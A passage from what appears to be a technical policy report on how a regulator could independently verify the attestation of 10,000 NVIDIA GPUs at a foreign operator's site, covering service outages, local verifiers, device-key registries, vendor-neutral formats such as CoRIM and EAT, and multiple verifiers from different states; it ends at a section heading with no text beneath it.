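The end of support for an old chip is a more likely problem than either. When the certificate on a driver or firmware manifest expires, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users to update to a version with a valid certificate. This works only while NVIDIA releases new versions for that GPU. The manifest certificates in Intel's sample token expire in late 2027. A GPU that could run nothing newer might then fail attestation even though nobody had altered it.

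NVIDIA's standard terms offer little protection against losing access. The agreement that covers the free research tier of attestation lets NVIDIA discontinue any part of its cloud services (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA promises only that it "will strive" to notify paying customers in advance. It may also terminate the agreement if a customer takes part in legal proceedings against it over the service, so a regulator that sued over false results could lose access to new results.

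The commercial attestation license falls under a separate agreement, which a regulator should check for similar clauses. NVIDIA's service level agreement applies to commercial licenses (NVIDIA, 2026) and may entitle a customer to a remedy for poor availability, but the regulator would still lack any inspection result lost to an outage.

### What to store and agree in advance

Stored copies of manifests and revocation answers let checks continue during an outage, but the policy must state how old the copies may be. Manifests can be kept for a long time, since the correct hashes for a given firmware version should not change. NVIDIA's RIM service sends no caching instructions, as the IETF notes, so the regulator has to choose the age limit.

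Revocation answers expire much faster. The caching function in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps an answer until the user's limit or the answer's next update time, whichever comes first. NVIDIA's example answer lasts one day, so this function couldn't cover a three-day outage. If the regulator used its own software to keep answers for seven days, a GPU revoked just after the last update could pass for almost a week. For weekly checks, the regulator could normally require answers less than a day old and accept older ones, up to seven days, only during a confirmed outage. It should treat those passes as provisional and repeat the checks when the service returns.

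NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, software that stores manifests and revocation answers on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access to it requires an agreement with the company. If a contractor supplies stored NVIDIA data to its own customers, the 2026 terms require it to publish how often it refreshes the data and to pass on revocations promptly. The contractor also must not stop its customers from querying NVIDIA directly. A regulator that uses a contractor should write the same duties into their contract and occasionally compare the stored answers with live ones.

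In escrow, a third party holds something and releases it under agreed conditions. The regulator can copy root certificates and published manifests, so it doesn't need escrow for them. Escrow is more useful for firmware source code, build tools and the instructions for running the revocation service.

Private signing keys are much more dangerous to hold. The chipmaker could split each key into five shares, held in different states, so that any three holders together could use it if the company failed. But three dishonest holders could also certify imitation devices. If nobody needs new certificates or firmware, it is safer for the chipmaker to sign a final list of valid devices and destroy the keys in front of witnesses.

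The regulator should keep a registry of known GPUs that records each one's identity number, public key and location, and the date on which an inspector confirmed them. If someone later steals an issuing key, the regulator can continue to accept the registered GPUs and refuse any others with certificates from that key. Secret Network similarly stopped admitting new machines and relied on a list of known ones when researchers showed that they could forge attestations from one generation of Intel processors. A registry doesn't help against an attacker who has extracted the key of a registered GPU.

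Intel's long notice before shutting down its certification interfaces suggests that a contract could realistically require two years' warning of a shutdown. The contract should also require notice of incompatible changes, certificate renewals, a sale of the company and any flaw in key generation. The company should have to report flaws within a few days of learning of them, since Estonia's authorities received no warning for half a year after Infineon knew of such a flaw.

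### What silence should mean

Without a rule for what to do when a revocation server doesn't respond, people may turn off revocation checking. Broadcom's *NSX Manager Returns HTTP 503 Due to CRL Checking Issues* describes a fault in network management software. When a revocation server didn't respond, requests piled up until users could no longer log in. One of Broadcom's two workarounds is to disable revocation checking. A regulator that did this would accept attestations signed with revoked keys.

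The rule should first require the regulator to find out why an attestation request got no answer. The regulator can keep a GPU of its own and attest it through the same services. If that GPU also gets no answer, the fault probably lies with the chipmaker or the network, and the operator's deadline should pause. If it passes, the operator might get 24 hours to retry before an inspector visits.

The rule should not treat a revoked certificate as if the chipmaker had failed to respond. NRAS returns separate error codes for a revoked certificate, a failed OCSP query and a missing manifest, so the rule can treat each one differently. The regulator should get these codes directly from NRAS, because an operator could fake an unsigned error message.

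The pause also needs a limit. After 14 days without the chipmaker's services, for example, the regulator could begin on-site inspections of a random sample of the GPUs. Waiting for the services to return would be riskier, because an operator could alter GPUs during a long outage and restore them before the next successful check.

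## How a regulator can run its own verifier

The regulator in A can appraise evidence on its own servers instead of asking NVIDIA for a verdict. NVIDIA would still certify the GPUs and publish the reference values, but the regulator would decide which GPUs pass. The regulator would count as an independent verifier because neither NVIDIA nor the operator would control it. Much of the software for this already exists, and NVIDIA publishes some of it.

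### What each arrangement still needs from NVIDIA

NVIDIA offers its customers three ways to appraise evidence. They can send it to NRAS, run a local verifier, or install Trust Outpost, which stores NVIDIA's data on their premises.

| Arrangement | Who appraises the evidence | What it still needs from NVIDIA | What NVIDIA can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA | A live verdict, manifests and certificate status | Which GPUs someone checks, when, and whether they pass |
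| Local verifier | Whoever runs the software | Manifests and certificate status | Which certificates and firmware versions someone asks about, and when |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | An agreement, the software and regular updates to the stored data | What the store requests, and whatever the agreement makes the customer disclose |

NVIDIA's *Integration Options* contradicts itself about the local verifier, saying it has "zero network dependencies after setup" but rating its network dependency as medium in the same comparison. The medium rating seems more accurate, because the design in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* calls the RIM and OCSP services. Intel confirms that the local GPU verifier its own service can use has the same dependence. It adds that this verifier's error handling doesn't yet match NRAS's, so a regulator should test whether the verifier distinguishes a revoked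 certificate from a failed query.

The term "local" can also mislead a regulator. For NVIDIA's customers, it usually means the verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside a protected environment the customer controls. If the regulator in A set up its verifier this way, the verifier would run on a server belonging to the operator in B, who could replace it with a program that always reports a pass. The operator's server should only collect the evidence, and the regulator should appraise it elsewhere.

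Trust Outpost comes closest to what a regulator needs, but its audit terms could let NVIDIA see which sites the regulator has been checking. Under the September 2026 terms for commercial use, NVIDIA or an independent auditor can inspect a customer's usage records, normally no more than once a year. The customer must keep those records for at least three years after its subscription ends. Software companies ordinarily use such audits to check that they have received their fees. The regulator should limit any audit to the number of licensed GPUs.

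### Secure against whom

NVIDIA rates the security of NRAS as "highest" and that of the other two options as "high", but doesn't specify what kind of attacker the ratings assume. The benefits it lists for NRAS are managed infrastructure, automatic updates and audit trails. NVIDIA also says that its RIM service keeps reference values outside the customer's infrastructure, where an intruder in the customer's network can't change them. For a hospital that rents a few GPUs and has no security engineers, NVIDIA's ranking is probably right.

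How the three options rank for the regulator depends on the attacker. NRAS is the weakest against a dishonest chipmaker or an order from C, because NVIDIA controls both the verdict and the data behind it. Against the operator in B, NRAS and a verifier on the regulator's premises offer similar protection, provided the regulator chooses the nonce and receives the result directly.

NVIDIA's verification service, NRAS, may be the strongest option against an outside hacker. NVIDIA has far more security staff than a new agency, and anyone who broke into the regulator's verifier could make it approve altered GPUs. The regulator therefore shouldn't run its own verifier unless it has the resources to protect one.

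### Setting up the verifier

1. Obtain the chipmaker's root certificates by more than one route. NVIDIA has separate roots for devices and manifests, so the regulator must check both. NVIDIA supplies a root certificate with its attestation software, and NVIDIA also runs a public website, NVIDIA Device Identity Services, for its attestation certificates. Comparing copies from different routes can expose tampering with one of them. But NVIDIA controls both of these, so the regulator should also buy a few GPUs on the open market, read their certificate chains, and compare the roots with those that regulators in other countries hold. That would expose a special root prepared for A.

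2. Deploy verifier software that the regulator's engineers can read. NVIDIA publishes its current attestation software development kit (SDK) under the open-source Apache 2.0 license, and anyone can build it from the source code. The regulator should do so, and should review the outside packages that the build downloads. It should also ask NVIDIA to confirm the license in writing, because the September 2026 terms include the SDK in a product that requires a paid license for commercial use.

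3. Collect reference values and revocation data. The regulator should download the signed manifest for every firmware version on its approved list. The RIM service's response includes a hash of the manifest and the date of its last update, as IETF shows, and both are worth recording. The SDK's local verifier takes its manifest store and its OCSP client as separate inputs, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification*. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* explains how to change the addresses of both services, so the regulator can direct the software to its own copies.

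4. Write the appraisal policy. It should require an approved firmware version, matching measurements, secure boot, closed debugging access and a known device key. It also needs a rule for withdrawn firmware. When NVIDIA revokes the certificate behind a manifest, it tells users to switch to another version, so all 10,000 GPUs could fail on the same day. A 14-day grace period would give an honest operator time to update. Birkholz and colleagues recommend attention to the confidentiality of appraisal policies, since they can help an attacker. But an operator has to know what the law requires, so the regulator should publish the tests and keep only the timing of checks secret.

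5. Issue challenges. The regulator should send each GPU its own nonce at a random time each week and record when the answer arrives. The operator may object to sending firmware details to a foreign authority. RFC 9334 allows the device's side to ask the verifier to attest to its own software first, and the operator could reasonably request this.

6. Keep the raw evidence. For each check, the regulator should save the GPU's report, its certificate chain, the nonce, the manifests and the revocation answers. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* shows how one of its tools can appraise evidence from saved files. The example sends the files to NRAS, so the regulator would need to test the same procedure with its local software. If someone finds a flaw in a firmware version in June, the archive will show which GPUs have been running that version since January.

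7. Sign the results with the regulator's own key. The key should stay in a separate security device that requires two officials to activate it. Each result should identify the GPU, the nonce, the time, and the versions of the policy and software. The operator should receive a copy of the result and the evidence so that it can run the same public software and challenge a mistake.

NVIDIA doesn't receive the evidence in step 3, but it can still guess which GPUs the regulator is checking because each OCSP query identifies a certificate. The regulator can hide the timing of its checks by querying all 10,000 device certificates every night in random order, whether or not it plans to challenge those GPUs the next day. NVIDIA would then know which GPUs are under supervision, but not which ones the regulator challenged or whether they passed.

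The policy also needs a separate rule for stored OCSP responses. A stored response can't contain a nonce that the regulator generates later, so the policy should check the response's signature and expiry time instead.

### Open verifier software

A regulator can build its own verifier instead of using NVIDIA's code. Veraison, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, provides components for building one, according to Arm's *Deploying Veraison on AWS*. Endorsers can submit reference values and trust anchors to Veraison through a standard interface, and developers can add support for new devices with plugins.

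The main obstacle is that Veraison may not support accelerators such as GPUs. In 2024, its listed endorsement formats covered Arm's protected environments, security chips known as TPMs, and a related software interface called Parsec, but not GPUs. Arm's *Use the verification service* (2026) shows that a running service accepts several more types of evidence, but a regulator should still expect to write or commission a GPU plugin unless it can confirm that one exists.

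NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the company uses some of Veraison's tools to help produce manifests for its network devices. As of July 2025, users needed a special compatibility version of one tool to work with those manifests, so even shared tools don't guarantee matching formats.

Trustee, part of the open-source Confidential Containers project, has more developed support for GPUs. It is designed mainly to release secrets, such as decryption keys, to software that passes attestation. One component appraises the evidence, another stores the reference values, and a third releases the secrets. Trustee can run on an ordinary server without a GPU, and NVIDIA's *Attestation* recommends running it in a separate trusted environment for production use.

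By default, however, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS. A regulator that installed Trustee without changing this setting would still depend on NVIDIA for every GPU verdict, even though the software is open.

As an alternative, Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, describes a local mode in its version of Trustee. The administrator enters the expected GPU measurements, and the software compares them without contacting NVIDIA. This would suit the rule in the example, because the regulator could enter only the measurements of firmware on its approved list. But according to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, version 1.12 of its OpenShift sandboxed containers doesn't support that mode. Red Hat also classes NVIDIA GPU attestation as a preview feature and doesn't recommend it for production.

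For now, NVIDIA's SDK is probably the quickest way to build a working GPU verifier. Relying on NVIDIA's code is less risky than relying on its verdicts, since the regulator can read the code, keep using a fixed version and compare its results with those of a second program. The regulator could write that second program itself, as a small tool that checks the signatures and compares the hashes. If the two programs give different results for a GPU, the regulator's engineers should investigate before anyone accuses the operator.

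### What Intel's change of certificates shows

Intel made a similar change for its processors when it moved users of its old attestation service to certificates that others can check themselves. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, who work at Intel and NVIDIA, write that this lets customers use an attestation service from a cloud provider or software company, or build a private one. Intel also sells verdicts through Intel Trust Authority. For NVIDIA's GPUs, they mention only NRAS.

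Intel's precedent shows that a chipmaker can let others verify its chips' attestations without giving them its private keys, and still run a commercial verification business. It is weaker evidence that a chipmaker would do this for a regulator, because Intel was responding to customers who wanted more control.

NVIDIA already provides part of what a regulator would need by publishing manifests and verifier code. The regulator could also ask it for a signed list of all revoked device certificates, as Intel provides for its processors. Downloading the whole list would reveal nothing about which GPUs the regulator was checking, and would make the nightly OCSP queries unnecessary.

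### What the chipmaker can still influence

A regulator that runs its own verifier removes NVIDIA's discretion over individual results. NVIDIA can no longer quietly pass a valued customer or drop a test from the policy. It also no longer sees the evidence directly, and an outage at NRAS doesn't stop the checks.

NVIDIA can still affect a result by revoking a GPU's certificate. The regulator could set its policy to flag that GPU for inspection instead of automatically declaring a breach. This would protect the operator if C ordered the revocation for political reasons, and the regulator would still follow up in case someone had stolen the GPU's key.

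False reference values would mislead the regulator's own verifier too. The regulator can limit how often this could happen by approving only two or three firmware versions at a time. It could also wait 30 days before approving an ordinary update, to give outside researchers time to examine it. Urgent security fixes would need faster approval, and researchers could still miss a well-hidden change.

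The verifier cannot detect flawed hardware, so if a design error makes a GPU sign a false measurement, even an honest verifier will pass it. The regulator also depends on the chipmaker when new hardware arrives. NVIDIA's confidential computing covers the Hopper and Blackwell generations, with Rubin to follow (Red Hat, 2026). For each new generation, the regulator will need new manifests and probably changes to its software.

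A chipmaker could also still issue false endorsements, perhaps because a state ordered it to. But the regulator can greatly reduce the opportunities for this by recording each GPU's key when the operator installs the GPU.

### Enrolling the 10,000 device keys

A certificate from NVIDIA shows that a GPU is genuine, but not that it belongs at the site in B. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about an employer that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A registry of device keys solves this problem, because the regulator relies on NVIDIA's certificate only during enrollment.

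The registry should contain each GPU's permanent identity key. The attestation key may change between startups, but the verifier can check that a listed identity key signed it. A device number alone isn't enough, because someone who could issue false certificates could put an existing number on a new key.

Suppose the operator has eight GPUs in each server, or 1,250 servers in total. Inspectors would enroll them as follows:

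1. They disconnect the server from the network, so that it can't forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere.
2. They connect the regulator's laptop and send a fresh nonce to each GPU.
3. They check the answers against NVIDIA's root certificate and the approved firmware list.
4. They record each identity key with the GPU's serial number and its position in the rack.
5. They open a random sample of servers to confirm that the GPUs are physically there.

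Two officials should sign each new entry in the registry, whoever witnesses the enrollment, because an intruder who could add an entry would be much more dangerous than a thief who copied the registry. The keys in it are public, so the thief couldn't use them to imitate a GPU.

The registry blocks some attacks completely and does nothing about others:

| Attack | Verifier that trusts NVIDIA's root | Verifier that trusts only the listed keys |
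|---|---|---|
| Someone with an issuing key certifies imitation GPUs after enrollment | They pass | They fail |
| The operator substitutes a genuine GPU from another site | It passes | It fails |
| The operator presents one GPU twice to hide a missing one | It can pass if nobody compares identities | The missing GPU's key gives no answer |
| NVIDIA certifies a key held outside a GPU before enrollment | It passes | It passes if the inspectors enroll it |
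| Someone extracts the key of an enrolled GPU | The imitation passes | The imitation passes |
| The operator moves an enrolled GPU to another building | It passes | It passes |
| NVIDIA's manifest approves altered firmware | It passes | It passes |

The main benefit is that any false certificate has to exist before the inspectors arrive. A state that decided to help the operator a year later would need an enrolled GPU's key, or would have to alter the firmware or reference values.

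A dishonest operator could exploit repairs. If 5% of the GPUs fail each year, the operator will replace about 500, or roughly ten a week. The regulator could accept a replacement for 30 days on the strength of NVIDIA's certificate and send inspectors once a month to enroll about 40 at a time. It should cap these temporary entries, or the operator could declare thousands of false repairs to avoid the registry. It should also delete the old GPU's key immediately, because a GPU reported as broken might still be working in another building.

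### Data and staff

Running a verifier takes little computing power or storage. If each of the 64 measurement records in a report contains a 48-byte hash, the hashes take up about 3 kilobytes. If the full report, certificates and revocation answers take up 20 kilobytes per GPU, a weekly check of 10,000 GPUs produces 200 megabytes. A year's archive would then fit on an inexpensive memory stick, at about 10 gigabytes. Even if each appraisal took a full second, one server could check all 10,000 GPUs in less than three hours.

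Enrollment takes much more work. At 20 minutes per server, 1,250 servers need about 417 hours. Three teams of two inspectors, each working seven hours a day on site, would finish in 20 working days. They could spread the work out if the operator installed the servers in stages.

After that, ordinary faults would take up much of the staff's time. Handling ten failed checks a week, at three hours each, would be most of one person's job. The regulator might also need two engineers to maintain the verifier, one specialist to review firmware updates and the policy, one person to protect the keys and servers, and one to organize inspections.

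At an assumed $200,000 a year each, those six people would cost $1.2 million a year, or 0.4% of the price of 10,000 GPUs at $30,000 each. A second site would need more inspectors and investigators, but could use the same software, policy and manifests. The harder problem for a new regulator will probably be hiring people who understand GPU firmware, since chipmakers want to hire them too.

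## Common formats for appraising chips from several vendors

Suppose the operator in B replaces 4,000 of its 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs with accelerators from a second company. Each chipmaker signs its own set of claims in its own encoding, so the regulator's new verifier can't read the accelerators' evidence. The regulator must either write a second parser, a program that decodes one vendor's format, or accept the second company's verdict, which it built the verifier to avoid.

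Four regulators that each check accelerators from five vendors would need 20 parsers between them. With a common format, each vendor would write one program to produce it and each regulator would write one to read it, for a total of nine.

Birkholz and colleagues write that evidence is often very specific to a vendor, but that a verifier can translate it into a vendor-neutral result, which lets the relying party use a simpler policy. A regulator that runs its own verifier has to do this translation itself.

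### From the chip's answer to the verdict

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standardizes how to query a device. The host server checks which algorithms the device supports, fetches its certificates, and requests its measurements. The device returns these in numbered blocks and can sign them together with the requester's nonce. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) lists the labels for these blocks, which include unchangeable startup code, firmware, hardware settings and the device's mode. A verifier can therefore tell that a block holds a firmware hash, but SPDM doesn't specify what the hash should be. The regulator needn't write its own SPDM software, because DMTF, the industry group behind the standard, publishes a reference implementation called *libspdm*.

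The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, standardizes how a device derives its keys as it starts. The chip combines its own secret with a hash of the first piece of firmware to make a new secret. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on. If someone alters an early piece, all the later secrets and keys change, so the altered chip can't sign as the original. Each stage can also write its measurements into the next certificate, so a verifier can read part of the chip's state from the certificate chain.

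The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) provides names and encodings for claims, such as a device's identity, model and debugging status. Most claims are optional, so profiles specify which ones a particular use needs. The profile by Poirier and colleagues puts SPDM evidence from devices such as GPUs into an EAT. It also has an entry for older devices that can't attest, containing model numbers copied from ordinary registers. A regulator must not count such an entry as attestation, even though it arrives in the same kind of token.

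*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, a format in which makers can write endorsements and the reference values that a verifier compares with a device's evidence. It also specifies how the verifier should process them. A manifest can include facts that the device doesn't report, such as a certification that applies only if the firmware matches a given hash.

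*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines EAR, a format for the verifier's verdict. The verifier rates a device in categories such as identity, configuration, hardware and the programs it runs. These categories come from a companion draft, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI). The possible ratings are "affirming", "warning", "contraindicated" and "none", and the overall rating can't be better than the worst category. The verifier can attach the raw evidence for an auditor or another verifier.

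The table gives each format's status as of November 26, 2026. The dates come from IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

| Format | What it standardizes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPDM | Requests for certificates and measurements | DMTF published version 1.4.0 in May 2025, and an ISO/IEC standard followed in February 2026 |
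| DICE | Keys and identities derived in layers | Published specifications of the Trusted Computing Group |
| EAT | Names and encodings of claims | RFC 9711, a Proposed Standard since April 2025 |
| EAT profile for assigned devices | SPDM evidence inside an EAT | First draft as a working group document, October 30, 2026 |
| CoRIM | Endorsements and reference values | Draft 12, November 1, 2026, in the working group's last call |
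| AR4SI and EAR | Attestation results | Draft 11, October 30, and draft 6, November 19, 2026 |

A last call is the working group's final round of comments before it sends a draft for approval. CoRIM is therefore fairly close to completion, although Fioccola (2026), in *draft-ietf-rats-corim-09 early Opsdir review*, still had minor concerns about draft 9 in January. IETF drafts expire after six months and can change at any time, so a rule that required "CoRIM" without a draft number would be ambiguous. A regulator could, however, safely cite RFC 9711 today.

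### What the vendors have adopted

NVIDIA's adoption of these formats varies by product. NRAS issues its verdicts as EATs, and NVIDIA's GPUs respond through SPDM. But according to the IETF working group's notes from April 2025, the GPUs' reference values used an older format, signed software identification (SWID) tags. The ConnectX-7 network card was then the only NVIDIA product that used CoRIM. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* now lists four networking products with CoRIM files.

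GPUs may be the next chips to get CoRIM files. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, describes how a verifier would report the comparison of GPU evidence with CoRIM files. It doesn't establish that NVIDIA already publishes those files. A regulator can check by looking at the `rim_format` field in each response from the RIM service. In April 2025 the value was "TCG" for SWID tags and "CORIM" for CoRIM.

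NVIDIA's networking files follow draft 6 of CoRIM, which Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2024) published in October and which expired the following April. Draft 7 removed two outer labels from the format, so the working group's engineers had to strip them from NVIDIA's file by hand before their own tool could read it. NVIDIA says it may change which draft it follows once the specification is final.

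The same notes criticize how NVIDIA fills in and distributes its CoRIM files. The ConnectX-7 entry names NVIDIA as the vendor but has no identifier for the type of product, so software can't pick out the values for one product. The file also doesn't name the profile it follows. Software has to follow a web address inside the file to find the certificate that verifies the signature, whereas the usual practice is to include the whole certificate chain. NVIDIA may have fixed some of this since April 2025, but its *COSE Validation* still describes the web address. It also describes a separate root certificate for CoRIM files, so a regulator that uses these files needs another trust anchor.

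The IETF list includes individual drafts of CoRIM profiles for Intel and Arm products. It includes none that names AMD, though AMD may be working on one elsewhere. A draft profile is weak evidence of adoption, because a company can help write one and never publish a manifest. Huawei employee Wei Pan is one of CoRIM's five authors, but that is weak evidence for the same reason. For now, Intel and AMD each use their own binary layout for the evidence their server processors sign, so a verifier needs a parser for each.

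The draft by Kostal and colleagues is the closest thing to a common result format for AI hardware. It combines the verdicts on an Intel processor, a virtual machine and one or more NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is meant to let customers who use several verifiers apply one policy to all the results. But it is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and many of its GPU fields have names beginning with `ear_nvidia`, so a second chipmaker would have to add its own fields.

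The draft's sample result also has no separate GPU claim for secure boot or debugging, though the current NRAS token includes both. A regulator that moved to the new format would have to ask for these claims explicitly.

### Two accelerators under one policy

The table applies the five tests in the regulator's policy to an NVIDIA GPU and to the operator's second type of accelerator, a hypothetical device that follows SPDM and the device profile by Poirier and colleagues but adds no claims of its own.

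| Policy claim | NVIDIA GPU | Second accelerator | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known device key | Identity key in the certificate chain | Identity key in the certificate chain | Exact |
| Approved firmware version | Driver and firmware versions | Firmware version block | Exact, with a separate list for each vendor |
| Matching measurements | 64 records, compared with NVIDIA's manifests | Up to 239 blocks, compared with the vendor's own values | Rough |
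| Debugging closed | `dbgstat` is "disabled" | Device mode block | Rough |
| Secure boot on | `secboot` is true | No standard block | No counterpart |

The device key translates exactly into the common format because both chips prove that they hold a private key, and the regulator only has to find the matching public key in its registry.

Matching measurements are only roughly comparable across vendors because each vendor decides what to measure. Suppose one accelerator measures its main firmware and the code that controls its memory, while another measures only its main firmware. Both chips could pass with every measurement matching, even if an operator had altered the memory code on the second. The regulator should ask each vendor which parts its measurements cover and set a minimum that all vendors must cover.

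RFC 9711 defines five levels of debug status. "Disabled" means that debugging is off now but may have been on earlier, while the next level up means that it has been off since the device started. SPDM's device mode block can show whether debugging is active and whether it has been active since the last reset. The regulator could therefore hold the second accelerator to the stricter standard, but the value in NVIDIA's sample token meets only the weaker one. To use a single policy for both chips, the regulator would have to accept the weaker standard or require NVIDIA to report more.

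SPDM has no standard block for secure boot. The vendor could include the setting in its hardware configuration block, but the regulator would need the vendor's documentation to find it. If the verifier treated the missing claim as false, all 4,000 new accelerators would fail. Treating it as true would let them pass without any evidence of secure boot. EAR's "none" rating records the gap accurately, but Fossati and colleagues point out that "none" can mean either that a category doesn't apply or that the information is missing, so the policy has to specify which of these is acceptable.

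The vendor could fill the gap with a CoRIM endorsement stating that every accelerator with a given startup-code hash runs only signed firmware. The verifier could then complete the fifth check, but it would be relying on the vendor's statement rather than on a setting the chip reported.

### One claim with several meanings

A common format lets the regulator's software find the secure boot claim in every token, but each vendor still defines what `true` means. Two chips could both accurately report that secure boot is on, even if one accepts only firmware signed by its maker and the other also accepts firmware signed by its owner, who may be the operator under inspection. Either chip might also accept an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

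The Kostal draft also has a claim called `secureboot`, but it concerns the operating system inside a virtual machine, not the GPU's firmware. Separate claims record whether Microsoft's default signing keys were in place and whether the system accepts test-signed programs. The draft's Intel debugging claim records whether the host can read a protected virtual machine's memory, which is different from debugging access to a chip. A regulator that matched claims by name alone would compare different things.

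RFC 9711 also changed the claim's name. NVIDIA's `secboot` matches earlier drafts of EAT, but the final standard uses `oemboot` and defines it as showing that the device started with software its manufacturer authorized. Software written to the final standard would not find `oemboot` in NVIDIA's sample token.

Vendor-neutral verdicts have the same weakness. In the draft's sample result, the Intel processor is rated "affirming" although its status is "OutOfDate" and the token lists two Intel security advisories. The GPU is also rated "affirming", although two groups of measurements, including its fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip), had no matching reference values. The sample is illustrative and mixes two generations of GPU, so it doesn't show how NVIDIA would treat a real device. But the format permits such a result, because the seriousness of a missing value depends on the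 verifier's policy. The regulator should therefore not rely on "affirming" until it has read the policy that the token identifies.

### Who could write the definitions

The IETF is a good place to settle encodings, but its working groups can't decide what a law in A requires. Many of the engineers who write its drafts work for the companies whose products the law would cover.

A group of regulators could write the definitions themselves and publish them as an EAT profile. A profile needs only a unique identifier, such as a web address, so the regulators wouldn't need the IETF's permission. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Linaro, an engineering company that works on Arm software, already use their own identifiers.

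A useful definition would be specific enough to test. For example, secure boot could mean that from reset until it accepts work, the accelerator runs only code signed with a listed key, that the operator can't change the list, and that the accelerator rejects firmware versions below a stated number. An independent laboratory could buy accelerators and try to boot altered firmware, firmware signed with an unlisted key, and firmware below the minimum version. If any of it ran, the vendor couldn't report the claim as true.

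The IETF working group's draft on geographic attestation results could give regulators a format for location claims. Regulators would still have to decide how precise a location must be and what evidence should support it.

Vendors have some reason to cooperate. Nertney and Gilson list inconsistent implementations and gaps in attestation policy standards among the problems NVIDIA has met. With agreed definitions, a chipmaker could answer one set of questions instead of a different set from each country. Small chipmakers would probably gain more than NVIDIA, since their accelerators would work with existing verifiers from the first sale.

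Under a common format with shared definitions, NVIDIA would lose some of its advantage as the vendor that regulators' software already supports, and it could no longer change what a claim means without telling anyone. Precise definitions also create legal risk for every vendor. A company that reports secure boot under its own vague description is hard to prove wrong, but under a precise definition, a failed laboratory test would be clear evidence of a false claim. Vendors may therefore agree quickly on encodings but resist definitions, unless regulators accept only chips that follow them.

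Existing accelerators limit how fast this could happen. A firmware update might add a missing claim, but it can't change what fixed startup code measures. For chips already in service, the regulator could accept a vendor's signed endorsement in place of the missing claim, and require the claim itself from the next generation.

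## Using several verifiers from different states

The regulator in A can rely on a verifier that its own staff run, but the government of B may not accept the results, because it could suspect A of rejecting valid attestations to harass a rival. If the rule comes from a treaty, other members may also want a verdict that doesn't depend on A alone. Several states could each run a verifier, and common formats would make it easier for them all to read the same evidence.

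People use "multiple verifiers" for three different arrangements:

| Arrangement | What each verifier does | If one verifier is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Composite appraisal | Judges a different component, such as the processor or the GPU | Its component can pass falsely |
| Redundant appraisal | Judges the same evidence about the same component | The others can outvote it |
| Joint signing | Adds a partial signature to one shared result | It still needs enough of the others to sign |

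A treaty could combine them. For example, three states could each appraise the same GPU evidence and then jointly sign one result.

### Why Intel and NVIDIA don't check each other's work

Intel Trust Authority and NVIDIA's NRAS perform a composite appraisal, in which Intel appraises only its own processor and NVIDIA appraises the GPU. Intel checks that the GPU result came from NRAS but doesn't repeat the appraisal, so if NRAS passes an altered GPU, Intel's token will also show it as passing.

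The second verifier also adds another way for the GPU result to be wrong. In Intel's sample token, NVIDIA's claims appear as ordinary fields, without a separate NVIDIA signature. A regulator that reads only this token relies on Intel to have copied them correctly. If an attacker had a 1% chance of taking over each service, independently of the other, the chance of a falsified GPU result would be about 2%. If both services appraised the same GPU and the regulator required both to pass it, the attacker would have to take over both, and the chance would be 0.01%.

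Intel's optional local verifier doesn't provide a second opinion on GPU evidence, because Intel uses it instead of NRAS. A regulator could get one by sending the same evidence to both NRAS and its own verifier, though both would still rely on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

### What the IETF has drafted

*Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why composite appraisal is useful in practice. A server can contain parts from many vendors, and a single verifier may not have enough information to judge them all. Some vendors also don't want to reveal their reference values or policies to a verifier that someone else runs.

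They describe two basic patterns. In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier splits up the evidence, sends each part to the verifier for that component and combines the answers. In the cascaded pattern, the verifiers form a chain, and each one appraises the part it can before passing everything to the next.

Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure, because it could approve altered devices or combine the answers wrongly. In a chain, any verifier could drop evidence or insert a false answer. Both patterns assume that verifiers fully trust the other verifiers they communicate with. That trust may be reasonable between companies in one supply chain, but not between rival states. A regulator can limit the damage by requiring the original signed answer from each component's verifier along with the combined result.

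*Handling Multiple Verifiers in the RATS Architecture* (Zhang, Labiod and colleagues, 2024) is mainly about redundant appraisal. In this design, the relying party sends the device one nonce, receives one signed report and forwards copies to several verifiers. It then combines the verifiers' results by its own rule, such as a majority vote.

They also warn about the passport model, in which the operator delivers the results. If one verifier passes a GPU and another fails it, the operator can show the regulator only the pass. The regulator should therefore collect the results directly, or refuse to decide until it has a result from every verifier on its list.

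Zhang and colleagues propose a "verifier manager" that recommends verifiers and lowers the reputation of those whose results are often in the minority. In a treaty, this could penalize verifiers for being right. Suppose NVIDIA's manifest lists a false hash and two verifiers accept it, but a third notices that the hash for an old version number has changed and fails the GPUs. The manager would penalize the third verifier.

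Neither draft is a finished standard. The 2024 draft expired in April 2025 with its security section still unwritten. The IETF working group published the composite draft as one of its own documents on May 5, 2026, and that version was set to expire on November 6. Treaty negotiators can borrow from both designs, but they would have to write the voting rules themselves.

### How several states can sign one result

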